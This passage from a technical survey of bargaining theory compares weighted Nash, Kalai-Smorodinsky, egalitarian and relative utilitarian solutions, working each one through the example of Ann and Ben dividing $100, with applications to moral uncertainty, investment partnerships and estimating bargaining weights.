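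Players can gain by bargaining together when some of the surplus is available without everyone's consent. Suppose a business earns $100 a day with two workers and $80 with one. If each worker bargains separately and expects the other to stay, only $20 depends on that worker's agreement, and splitting it equally with the employer gives each worker $10. If the workers bargain together and can shut down the business, they get half of the whole $100, or $25 each. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, find that a merger can also help when the two players operate in separate markets. Their leading example is cable operators that negotiate with broadcasters over carrying their signals.

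The two workers gain by changing what the employer gets without them, and that payoff belongs in d. Giving them a weight for their numbers as well would count the same advantage twice. Numbers are harder to handle when subgroups can make their own deals, as the two Anns could if they had a project that didn't need Ben. Ray and Vohra (2025) write that economists have no widely applicable account of how a group divides a surplus in such cases.

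### Weighting the people a player might be

Anbarci and Sun credit Harsanyi and Selten's 1972 paper with the first axioms for weighted Nash solutions. The exponents in that paper are probabilities. Suppose Ann and Ben, both risk neutral this time, have $100 to divide, and Ann gets nothing without a deal. Ben has a fallback worth $60 with a probability of 10%, and otherwise has nothing. Only Ben knows which is true. Game theorists call the two possible Bens types. Harsanyi and Selten give each type its own place in the product and use its probability as the exponent:

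(Ann's expected gain) × (gain of the Ben with no fallback)^0.9 × (expected gain of the Ben with $60)^0.1.

This is the 100th root of the product for a crowd of 100 Anns, 90 Bens with nothing and 10 Bens with $60. The exponents of Ben's two types add up to 1, which is also Ann's exponent, so the probabilities divide Ben's weight between his types without favoring either player. Citing Harsanyi and Selten is therefore not enough to justify a weight of 0.7 for one player.

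An arbitrator can't ask Ben about his fallback and pay him accordingly, because a Ben with nothing would claim to have $60. The solution is therefore limited to schemes in which neither type gains by lying. The best such scheme here gives $50 to a Ben who reports no fallback. A Ben who reports $60 has a 50% chance of getting the entire $100, and otherwise the talks fail. A Ben with nothing can't gain by lying, since a 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 to him. A Ben with the $60 fallback expects $80 instead of $60, and Ann expects $45.

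The probabilities become exponents because of an axiom called player splitting, which says that the solution should stay the same if we divide a type into two that differ only in name. With probabilities as exponents, splitting the 90% type into two 45% types leaves the solution unchanged, because x^0.45 × x^0.45 = x^0.9.

Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, give an example in which splitting matters, so the axiom is less harmless than it looks. The possible agreements are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). A coin toss between the first two is inefficient, since it gives each player 0.5 on average and both would prefer 0.7. The example then splits one type of each player into two that differ only in their label. When both players are of these types, the rule picks (1, 0) if their labels differ and (0, 1) if they match.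 With both labels equally likely, each player again expects 0.5, but whichever agreement results is efficient. Expecting only 0.5 can discourage other types from posing as this one, so splitting gives an efficient rule a deterrent it did not have before.

A more serious problem in Ann and Ben's case is that the talks sometimes fail even though a deal would benefit both. After a failure, Ann knows that Ben has $60, and both would gain by reopening the talks and giving him $80. But if Ben expects this, he will claim to have $60 even when he has nothing, and the scheme no longer works. Van Damme and Lang conclude that Harsanyi and Selten's solution, which is generally inefficient, isn't viable when the players can renegotiate.

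They also prove that if the efficient agreements lie on a straight line and every combination of fallbacks is possible, a rule that avoids the waste by always producing an efficient agreement can't make a player's expected payoff depend on that player's fallback. Ben would have to get the same amount, at least $60, whether he had a fallback or not.

### Moral theories as bargainers

Degrees of belief, or credences, can also serve as weights when the bargainers are moral theories and one person is unsure which is right. That person still has to act. A popular proposal is to average the theories' ratings of each action, weighting each theory by the person's credence in it. This requires the ratings to be on a common scale, and it is far from clear that utilitarianism and a theory of absolute prohibitions have one.

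In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) avoid this requirement by treating the theories as players who bargain over what the person will do. They choose the weighted Nash solution, which needs no common scale, and set each theory's exponent equal to the person's credence in it. They drop symmetry because differences in credence must affect the choice.

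When the weights are degrees of belief, splitting a theory into two identical versions doesn't change the result. Suppose a person has 60% credence in theory A and 40% in theory B, and then describes A as two theories that agree about everything, with 30% each. The factors x^0.3 and x^0.3 multiply to x^0.6, so the person does the same thing as before. If every theory had an equal weight, the split would raise A's combined weight from 1/2 to 2/3. If the person followed the theory with the highest credence, the split would switch the choice from A to B. But if the two versions of A rate some actions differently, their factors no longer combine, and the result can change.

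The bargaining approach tends to select a compromise when one is available. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, three options have values (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two theories, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The solution is the compromise, (0.7, 0.7), for any credence in the first theory from 30% to 70%.

The approach has more trouble when there are only two options and the theories rank them in opposite orders. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if the disagreement point gives each theory its worst rating, the solution is a lottery whose odds are the credences. Suppose a person has 51% credence in a theory on which option 1 is slightly better and 49% in a theory on which option 1 is a catastrophe. The solution is then to choose option 1 with a probability of 51%, however bad the catastrophe, because multiplying a theory's ratings by a million doesn't affect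 a Nash solution.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, consider this insensitivity a virtue because it prevents a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes from determining every choice. But it also means that a theory with 49% credence has no extra influence on the one decision that is, according to that theory, a matter of life and death. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that their approach was inferior to at least one version of averaging. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open.

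The disagreement point is also hard to defend, since theories don't really negotiate and there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using each theory's worst outcome, a lottery in which each theory dictates with a probability equal to its credence, or a fixed choice such as doing nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead imagine that each theory owns a share of the person's money equal to the person's credence in it, and spends that share as it likes if there is no deal. The theories then bargain with equal weights, so credence affects the disagreement point but not the exponents.

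The two approaches can give different advice. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is giving away her savings. Under total utilitarianism, the view that there should be as much happiness as possible, spending everything on a fertility charity scores 10, on a contraception charity −10, and on malaria nets 3. Under anti-natalism, the view that we should not create new people, the scores are −10, 10 and 3. If Jane has equal credence in both theories, their separate donations would cancel out, so the bargain is to spend everything on malaria nets. The table shows the results if her credence in total utilitarianism is 60%.

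| Where the credences enter | Fertility charity | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| As exponents, with doing nothing as the disagreement point | 0% | 100% |
| As shares of the money, with equal exponents | 12% | 88% |
| As both | 17% | 83% |

In the last two rows, the disagreement point is 60% of the money for fertility and 40% for contraception, which scores 2 and −2 under the theories. The last row counts Jane's credences twice. Treating credence as ownership seems better when there is money to divide, because it specifies what happens without an agreement and uses each credence once. It is less natural for choices with nothing to own, such as whether to break a promise.

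### Weighting partners by what they put in

We can turn investments into weights by treating each dollar as one of Kalai's copies. Partners who put in $75 and $25 then count as 75 and 25 bargainers. With linear utilities, every dollar earns the same return, as in a company that pays dividends per share.

An investment can enter a bargaining problem in other ways. Suppose A puts $75 and B puts $25 into a project that needs both of them and will pay $200.

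| How the investments enter | A's and B's money | Profit after recovering the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, because the money is already spent | $100 and $100 | $25 and $75 |
| As disagreement payoffs, because each can still withdraw | $125 and $75 | $50 and $50 |
| As prior claims, which the partners repay before dividing the rest | $125 and $75 | $50 and $50 |
| As weights of 3/4 and 1/4 | $150 and $50 | $75 and $25 |

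If the partners bargain before spending anything, their investments belong in d, since each partner keeps the money if there is no deal. Once they have spent it, d is zero for both, and A does badly unless a contract or a shared sense of what A is owed protects the $75. A's claim is to that particular sum, so the natural way to respect it is to repay the $75 first. The claim does not entitle A to three-quarters of the profit as well. For that, A needs the further principle that profit should be proportional to investment, and B can object that the project would have earned nothing if either partner had been missing.

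He, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investment with Payoff-Sharing Mechanism for Cooperative Decision-Making in Network Design Games*, use investment weights in a simulation of public transport in Zurich and Winterthur. Each city's operator first builds part of its own network. The two then pool the rest of their budgets, plan further lines together, and divide the surplus using a weighted Nash solution in which each operator's weight is its share of the pool. He and colleagues assume that Zurich's budget is ten times Winterthur's and that both pool the same fraction, so Winterthur's weight is 1/11.

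With equal weights, Winterthur's payoff improved by at least 99% once the cities pooled more than 37% of their budgets. With investment weights, the guaranteed improvements were only 6% and 26%, depending on how much they pooled. Closer cooperation could also hurt the smaller city. When the pooled fraction rose from 47% to 80%, Zurich's improvement went from 59% to 61%, while Winterthur's fell from 42% to 35%. (In a single round with fixed weights and transferable payoffs, both gains would rise or fall together, so the drop presumably reflects how the networks and disagreement payoffs change over the three simulated years.)

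The disagreement point d in this model is what each city would achieve by spending its whole budget alone. Zurich's money already helps it through d, so the weight gives it a second advantage. He and colleagues acknowledge that a budget has both effects. The weight would be easier to defend if the cities had agreed in advance that every franc should earn the same return. Without such an agreement, Winterthur could reply that it committed the same fraction of its budget as Zurich.

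The choice of which gains to share mattered even more than the weights. In another version, Zurich kept the gains that arose inside its own network and shared only those from Winterthur's. Winterthur's improvement was then 12% when the cities pooled a third of their budgets and 3% when they pooled 80%, although the weights were equal. Negotiating over the definition of the surplus may therefore matter more to a partner than negotiating over the exponent.

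*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2023) measures contribution by results instead of money. Its method trains a neural network on a main task and several helper tasks, and treats the tasks as players who bargain over each small change to the network. A task's gain is how much the change improves performance on it, and disagreement means leaving the network as it is. The tasks' bargaining weights adjust during training according to how well the network handles new examples of the main task. The method outperformed its competitors on several benchmarks. This works because all the tasks serve one goal. Zurich and Winterthur have separate goals, so they would have to agree on what counts as a contribution before anyone could measure it.

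## Comparing fairness-based solutions, with equal and unequal weights

Most of the weights so far have been exponents in a Nash product. The main alternatives are based on ideas about fairness: players should get equal fractions of the best they could hope for, or equal gains, or the largest total gain once both players' gains are on a common scale. Each of these rules also has a weighted form. Depending on the rule, favouring Ann two to one can give her from $18.10 to $93.75 of the $100 she is dividing with Ben.

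### Equal fractions of the best possible gain

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms, which also lead to a single solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement that gives both players the same fraction of their own largest possible gain. A player's largest possible gain is the most that player could gain from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than at d.

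Ann's largest possible gain is 100, and Ben's is 10, the square root of 100. If Ann gets a share t of the money, she has a fraction t of her largest gain, and Ben has √(1 − t) of his. These fractions are equal when t is about 0.618, so Ann gets $61.80 and Ben gets $38.20. Each has 61.8% of their largest possible gain, so neither can complain of having given up a larger fraction than the other.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but gives up IIA. Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, uses an example to show why someone might give it up. Abe and Bea are dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, but Abe is full after two-thirds. If Abe could eat the whole serving, the problem would be symmetric and each would get half. Half each is still possible when he can't, so by IIA the Nash solution still picks it. Abe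 then gets 75% of what he wants and Bea gets 50%. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Abe 40% of the broccoli and Bea 60%, so each gets 60% of what they want.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced IIA with individual monotonicity. Suppose new agreements become available, and player 1's largest possible gain stays the same, but player 2 can now get at least as much as before for any given gain to player 1. Individual monotonicity requires that player 2 not end up worse off.

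The Nash solution can violate this requirement. Suppose the efficient agreements run in straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). Both solutions pick (0.75, 0.75). Then an agreement worth (1, 0.7) becomes available. The Nash solution moves to it because the product rises from 0.56 to 0.70, but player 2 loses 0.05 and would be better off hiding the new agreement from the arbitrator. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (0.77, 0.77), and both players gain.

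Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, considers the solutions that satisfy symmetry, scale invariance and a weak form of efficiency. Among these, only Nash's satisfies IIA and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity. A solution that satisfies both IIA and monotonicity must therefore violate at least one of the first three conditions.

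### Weighting the fractions

William Thomson's weighted version, from 1994, fixes the ratio of the two fractions. If Ann's weight is 2/3, her fraction must be twice Ben's, so t = 2√(1 − t). Ann gets $82.84, which is 82.8% of her largest gain, and Ben gets $17.16, which gives him 41.4% of his.

Thomson's rule can waste utility. Suppose Ann and Ben can both have their best outcome, worth 1 to each of them, at the same time. The rule gives Ann 1 and Ben only 0.5, because his fraction must be half of hers, although he could get more without reducing her utility. Dubra (1998), in *An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, avoids this waste. His version starts from Thomson's agreement and, if one player can still gain without the other losing, moves to the efficient agreement that gives that player the largest such gain, so Ben also gets 1.

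The repair makes the rule discontinuous. Suppose Ann could now get 1.01 if Ben got nothing, and the players can use lotteries between this and the agreement worth 1 to each. Moving beyond Thomson's agreement to give Ben more would now reduce Ann's utility, so Dubra's rule stops there, which gives Ann about 1.005 and halves Ben's utility to about 0.50.

García Segarra and Ginés Vilar, in *Weighted Proportional Losses Solution*, avoid both problems by applying the weights to what the players give up. If Ann's weight is 2/3, Ben must give up twice as large a fraction of his best possible utility as she does of hers. Ann then gets $75, giving up 25% of her best, and Ben gets $25, giving up 50% of his. When Ann's best outcome rises to 1.01 in the earlier example, Ben keeps about 0.98. With equal weights, all three rules give the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. An arbitrator who decides to favour Ann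 two to one must also choose whether to apply the weights to gains or to sacrifices, and that choice changes each player's share by $7.84.

Each of the three weighted versions has just one weight, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky axioms without symmetry allow many more rules. García Segarra and Ginés Vilar describe a result by Peters and Tijs that builds such rules from curves. Each player's gain is measured as a fraction of the most that player could gain, and a curve runs from a point on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1), with neither player's fraction falling along the way. A rule that always picks the efficient agreement on this curve is scale invariant and monotonic. The curve could favour Ann when the players can achieve only a little together and Ben when they can achieve a lot, so no single number would describe the rule's bias.

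Dubra therefore added a restricted form of IIA. Driesen (2012) explains in *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution* that it applies only if both players' largest gains shrink in the same proportion, on the reasoning that this leaves their relative bargaining power unchanged. It doesn't apply to Abe's small appetite, which reduces what he could get but not what Bea could. With this axiom added, a single weight determines the rule.

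### Equal gains, and why they need a common scale

The egalitarian solution picks the best agreement that gives both players the same gain in utility. For Ann and Ben, that means x = √(100 − x), so Ann gets $9.51, Ben gets $90.49, and each has a utility of 9.51.

These shares are so lopsided because Ann's utility runs from 0 to 100 and Ben's from 0 to 10. Treating one unit of hers as equal to one unit of his assumes that $10 benefits Ann as much as $100 benefits Ben. Nothing in the example supports that assumption, because the units of both utility functions are arbitrary. If we count Ann's utility in cents, the egalitarian solution gives her about 10 cents. If we instead multiply Ben's utility by 10, so that both scales run to 100, she gets $61.80, as under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

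The egalitarian solution thus gives up scale invariance, and it makes sense only if we can compare one person's gain with another's. Kalai (1977) acknowledged this in the subtitle of *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations: Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. In return, the solution satisfies both IIA and monotonicity. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended it to games in which subgroups can make their own deals. They describe its idea as equal compensation for cooperating and prove that, given some other weak axioms, only solutions of this kind are monotonic.

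The solution is also only weakly efficient, meaning that no agreement is better for both players. If Ben can gain at most 5, and Ann could gain 10 without reducing his gain, the solution still gives each of them 5.

Kalai's proportional solutions are the weighted form of equal gains. They fix the ratio of the two gains, so a ratio of two to one in the stated units gives Ann $18.10. A ratio of ten to one gives her $61.80, which is also what she gets with equal gains if both scales run to 100. So "ten to one in Ann's favour" can describe the same rule as "equal gains", and we can't tell whether a proportional weight favours anyone until we know which utility scales it applies to. In the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, by contrast, a weight of 2/3 for Ann favours her and gives her the same money whatever units we use for her utility.

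Even people who agree that utilities are comparable can disagree about what to equalize. Nalebuff describes a negotiation over $5 million in savings between his company and one 2,000 times its size. The larger company asked for $4 million, arguing that money mattered less to it, so $4 million would benefit it about as much as $1 million would benefit Nalebuff's company. Nalebuff's side used the same comparison to argue for the opposite split, replying that if money mattered so little to the larger company, it could easily give up $4 million.

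*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) treats equal gains and equal sacrifices as rival ideas of fairness. In Ann and Ben's stated units, equal gains give Ann $9.51, while equal sacrifices give her $92.70 and leave each player 7.30 units short of their best outcome. Maximizing the sum of the raw utilities would give her $99.75.

Rachmilevitch also offers a moral reason to keep scale invariance when utilities are comparable. Suppose utilities measure how much each player would pay for the good. Scale invariance then requires that a player's share not depend on how intensely the other player wants the good, so neither can take advantage of the other's low willingness to pay. This seems right for dividing a windfall, but wrong for dividing medicine that one person needs far more than the other. Peitler makes a similar point about an item that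 one person values at $100 and another at $50. It seems reasonable to give the item to the first person, but a scale-invariant rule must treat this case just like one in which both value it at $50.

### The largest total of fractions

The relative utilitarian solution also measures each player's gain as a fraction of the most that player could gain, but it maximizes the sum of the fractions instead of making them equal. Each dollar moved from Ben to Ann raises her fraction by 0.01. It lowers his by less than 0.01 until he is down to $25, and by more after that. The sum is therefore largest when Ann gets $75 and Ben gets $25. Their fractions are then 0.75 and 0.5, for a total of 1.25, compared with about 1.24 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

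This rule is fair in the sense that it counts an equal fraction of a person's best outcome equally, whoever gets it. It doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum. If Ann and Ben are both risk neutral, their fractions add up to 1 however they divide the whole $100, so the rule accepts every such division, including $100 for either player.

A small change can turn that indifference into a strong preference. Suppose one agreement gives Ann her best outcome and Ben 0.01 of his, while the two players' fractions still add up to about 1 in every other agreement. The relative utilitarian solution picks that agreement, but the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions stay near half each. Steinerberger compares Ann to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", who gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require them. He finds that if we plot the two players' fractions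 on a graph, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky agreements are never more than about 0.37 apart, whereas the relative utilitarian agreement can be about 0.71 from either.

Someone also has to decide which outcomes set the ends of the scale. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) discuss a choice between two options for five children. Under one, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If these are the only outcomes on the scale, each child's preferred option counts as 1 and the other as 0, so the option with the extra toys wins by four to one. If the scale also includes outcomes in which one of the other four dies, an extra toy counts for almost nothing, and the option that saves the child wins.

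Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of relative utilitarianism, one scaled by the available options and the other by everything possible in the setting. The bargaining solution uses the available options, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does, so an arbitrator who knows that one side has far more at stake should not mistake equal fractions of each side's scale for equal benefits.

### Whether a fair arbitrator has to toss a coin

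Peitler argues for the relative utilitarian solution from how an arbitrator should value lotteries. When two people, Ann and Ben, want one indivisible item, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both require a coin toss. But an arbitrator who follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms must value the toss at the average of the values of its two results. That average can't be higher than both values, so the toss can't be better than giving the item to Ann and also better than giving it to Ben. Under the relative utilitarian solution, the arbitrator may give the item directly to either of them.

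Most people would still feel that a toss is fairer. Peitler attributes this feeling, at least in part, to things the example should leave out. The loser of a public toss may feel better treated than someone the arbitrator passed over, but then the players get utility from the procedure as well as from the item. A toss is also an obvious way to choose between equally good options, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend.

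To set these reasons aside, Peitler imagines players who care only about who gets the item and an unbiased arbitrator who doesn't know the players' identities. The only way to randomize is with a device that may destroy the item. Suppose it does so 99% of the time and otherwise picks a winner with equal odds. Each player then has a 0.5% chance of getting the item, but the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still require the arbitrator to use the device. The relative utilitarian solution forbids using it, even if the risk of destruction is tiny.

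On this view, fairness requires giving both players equal consideration but not equal expected outcomes. Peitler adds that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one party in over 94.5% of its cases. That is weak support, since an arbitrator in a commercial dispute is often deciding which side is right, whereas Peitler's two players have equal claims. The destructive device is a better argument, but it mainly counts against insisting on equal chances however high the risk of losing the item. Someone could reasonably accept a 1% risk and refuse a 99% risk. That person has to deny that a lottery is worth only the average of its results, a position Peitler traces to a 1967 paper by Peter Diamond.

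Two of Peitler's axioms express this view of lotteries. If an agreement is among the best when lotteries are unavailable, it must remain among the best when they are available. If two agreements are both among the best, so is every lottery between them. Peitler combines these with efficiency, scale invariance, the weaker symmetry axiom for rules that select sets, and a version of IIA that applies only when each player's largest gain stays the same. Only the relative utilitarian solution satisfies all these axioms. For two players, the proof takes four steps.

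1. Measure gains as fractions and suppose the only efficient agreements are (1, x) and (x, 1). The rule must select both, because the problem is symmetric.
2. Allow lotteries. Both agreements are still best, so every point on the line between them is too. The fractions add up to 1 + x everywhere on this line.
3. Take any other problem in which each player's largest gain is 1. Choose x so that the line just touches S. By the weaker IIA, the rule selects the points where they touch, which are the agreements with the largest sum.
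4. Scale invariance extends the result to problems in other units.

### What the weighted relative utilitarian rule requires

The weighted form maximizes a times Ann's fraction plus (1 − a) times Ben's. Kalai derived the weighted Nash solutions by dropping symmetry from Nash's axioms, but Peitler shows that dropping it here also allows other rules.

One of these rules maximizes the unweighted sum and breaks every tie in favour of player 1. Suppose an arbitrator can divide $100 between two risk-neutral people, Ann (player 1) and Ben, or invest it in a venture that pays Ben $100 for certain and also pays Ann $100 with some probability. If that probability is zero, an arbitrator following the rule gives Ann all $100. If it is one in a million, the arbitrator chooses the venture, and Ann's expected payoff falls to a hundredth of a cent. Peitler's continuity axiom excludes this rule by requiring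 some probability at which the venture is exactly as good as giving Ann the $100. With weights of 2/3 for Ann and 1/3 for Ben, that probability is 1/2, where both options have a weighted sum of 2/3 (counting $100 as 1).

Another remaining rule trades Ann's gains against Ben's at different rates depending on how well off the players are. Peitler excludes it with an independence axiom, which requires two equally good agreements to stay equally good when each is mixed with the same chance of both players getting their best outcomes. Adding continuity and independence and dropping symmetry leaves only the weighted relative utilitarian solutions.

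With a weight of 2/3, Ann gets $93.75. If she and Ben are both risk neutral, she gets everything, even with a weight of 0.51. This rule is therefore a poor way to favour someone slightly when the players are dividing money and neither is very risk averse.

### Favouring Ann two to one under each rule

Gerchak (2016) warns in *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that people have begun to use weights in applied work, such as work on supply chains, without understanding well what the weights imply. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters.

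| Rule | Ann's money with equal weights | Ann's money at two to one | Ann's money at two to one if Ben is also risk neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | $66.67 | $80.00 | $66.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, weights on gains | $61.80 | $82.84 | $66.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, weights on sacrifices | $61.80 | $75.00 | $66.67 |
| Relative utilitarian | $75.00 | $93.75 | $100.00 |
| Egalitarian or proportional, in the stated units | $9.51 | $18.10 | $66.67 |

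With equal weights, Ben does better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution than under Nash's. When Ann's weight is twice Ben's and the weights apply to gains, he does worse. The Nash weights apply to percentage changes in the players' gains, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky weights apply to the fraction of best utility that each player gets. Ben's fraction must therefore be half of Ann's, which works out to 41%. Because his utility is the square root of his money, he needs only 17% of the money to reach that level. The two solutions agree when Ann's weight is 0.6, and both then give her $75.

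If both players are risk neutral, every rule in the table except the relative utilitarian one gives a player with a weight of 2/3 two-thirds of the money. Someone who tests a weight only in this case could easily miss that the choice of rule matters.

### Rules between the classic solutions

An arbitrator could combine several ideas of fairness by guaranteeing each player at least the smallest payoff that any of them would give that player. Rachmilevitch (2012) considers such a guarantee based on equal gains, equal sacrifices and the largest total utility. For two players, he proves that a continuous, scale-invariant rule always satisfies this guarantee if and only if it gives each player at least the smaller of that player's Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky payoffs. Any such rule must give Ann between $61.80 and $66.67.

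If the guarantee covers only equal gains and the largest total, the rule must be Nash's. We can choose units in which the $66.67 split both equalizes the gains and maximizes their sum, so no compromise between the two is needed. If the guarantee covers only equal gains and equal sacrifices, the rule must be Kalai and Smorodinsky's, because both criteria select the same split when both scales run from 0 to 1. An arbitrator therefore has a reason to use either solution even if utilities are comparable in principle but nobody knows the right scale.

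The Nash solution is also a compromise between the other two scale-invariant rules, the Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions. Rachmilevitch cites Cao's proof that it always lies between them when the relative utilitarian solution gives a single answer, as it does for Ann and Ben. Nalebuff considers the same range but objects to Nash's solution. If we apply Nash's axioms to sacrifices instead of gains, Abe gets a third of the broccoli instead of half, so each side can argue for the framing that suits it. Under a weaker version of Nash's axioms, any efficient rule that gives the same answer in both framings must lie between the Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions, which both meet this condition themselves.

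Other compromises start from the egalitarian solution, which gives Ann $9.51, far less than $50, half of her best outcome. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2019), in *The midpoint-constrained egalitarian bargaining solution*, proposed making gains as equal as possible while giving each player at least half of their best outcome, or 1/n of it with n players. Ann then gets exactly $50.

Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, start at the same minimum but then give both players equal gains in utility. Ann's half is worth 50 to her and costs $50, and Ben's is worth 5 to him and costs $25. The remaining $25 raises each player's utility by about 1.93, so Ann gets $51.93 and Ben gets $48.07. Five familiar axioms lead to this rule: symmetry, weak efficiency, a limited form of monotonicity, the guarantee of half, and superadditivity, which says that players should not lose by settling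 two problems together instead of separately. The rule still depends on a comparison of utilities, but much less than the egalitarian solution does, because Ann gets at least $50 and Ben at least $25 whatever units we choose.

Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, instead connects Nash's solution to Kalai and Smorodinsky's, using weights that are not assigned to the players in advance. In the simplest case, an arbitrator consults an expert who accepts a range of weights and judges each agreement by whichever weight makes it look worst. The player with the smaller fraction therefore gets the larger weight. The result is the Nash solution if the expert accepts only equal weights, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if the expert accepts every weight from 0 to 1.

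A range from 0.48 to 0.52 gives Ann $64.86. Any symmetric range that reaches down to about 0.447 gives her $61.80, so the rule can select Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution even when the expert isn't very averse to inequality. In Nakamura's general version, the arbitrator can consult several experts and takes the highest of their scores for each agreement. The rule treats the players alike throughout, so it can use unequal weights without being biased towards either of them.

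### Which rule suits which purpose

The table applies to convex two-player problems in which the players can always throw utility away. "Weak" efficiency means only that no agreement is better for both players.

| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Scale invariance | IIA | Individual monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weighted Nash | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
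| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thomson's weighted version | Weak | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dubra's weighted version | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weighted proportional losses | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian | Weak | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proportional | Weak | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative utilitarian | Yes | For the selected set | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted relative utilitarian | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
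| Half of the best outcome, then equal gains | Weak | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The weighted Nash solution is the natural starting point for predicting an agreement, because models of offers and refusals lead to it and give its weight a meaning. Predicting with another rule requires either a procedure that leads to it, such as Moulin's auction for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, or evidence that people settle that way.

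An arbitrator who can't compare the parties' utilities has good reason to prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if either side could hide or block possible agreements, because individual monotonicity removes some of the incentive to do so. If the main worry is that one side will invent attractive but unrealistic options to raise its apparent best outcome, Nash's solution is safer, because under IIA adding an option can't change the result unless the rule then picks one of the new agreements.

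When the weight comes from the number of people on each side, it changes the outcome under some solutions but not others. Two Anns who both enjoy whatever their side gets would have $80 under Nash's solution and $93.75 under the relative utilitarian one. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution they would have $61.80, the same as one Ann, because that division gives all three people the same fraction of their maximum gain. García Segarra and Ginés Vilar note that Kalai had already found that copying players doesn't produce weights for monotonic solutions like this one. Weighting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution by group size therefore requires a different argument.

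The egalitarian and proportional solutions suit cases in which the parties accept a common measure of benefit, such as years of healthy life or the cost of repairing each side's damage, before they know what it implies for them. A two-to-one ratio then has a definite meaning, and people can argue about whether it is deserved. The relative utilitarian solution suits an arbitrator who has many indivisible things to allocate and cares about the total benefit, provided that the same person doesn't keep losing. It is hard to recommend for a single division of money between two people, because it counts $50 each and $100 for one of them as equally good.

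## Checking that a weight measures bargaining power

When player 1 gets $70 of $100 and player 2 gets $30, an analyst can always find a weight that fits. With linear utilities, a weight of 0.7 on player 1 fits if neither player has a fallback, but equal weights fit if player 1 has a fallback worth $40 and player 2 has none. The first explanation attributes the unequal split to how the players divide the surplus, rather than to what player 1 could have without a deal. An analyst who uses the 0.7 to predict the pair's next agreement needs to know which explanation is true.

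### One agreement fits many weights

When both players have linear utility, the weighted Nash solution gives player 1 their own fallback plus a fraction of whatever the agreement adds. If M is the money to divide and a is player 1's weight, player 1 gets

d1 + a × (M − d1 − d2).

One agreement gives us one equation, but a, d1 and d2 may all be unknown. Even if we know that player 2 has no fallback, a smaller weight and a larger fallback for player 1 can produce the same split. Every row of this table fits the $70/$30 split.

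| Player 1's fallback | Player 1's weight | Player 1's money if the sum doubles to $200 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.70 | $140 |
| $20 | 0.625 | $132.50 |
| $40 | 0.50 | $120 |
| $50 | 0.40 | $110 |
| $60 | 0.25 | $95 |

The last column shows how to tell the rows apart. A weight of 0.7 applies to every extra dollar, so doubling the sum to $200 gives a split of $140 and $60. A $40 fallback stays at $40, and the players share the extra $100 equally, which gives $120 and $80. The weight is the change in player 1's money divided by the change in the total.

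This doubled-pie test doesn't reveal both fallbacks. With equal weights, fallbacks of $40 and $0 lead to the same agreements as fallbacks of $50 and $10. The test also relies on the fallbacks staying fixed when the sum grows, and in many disputes they don't.

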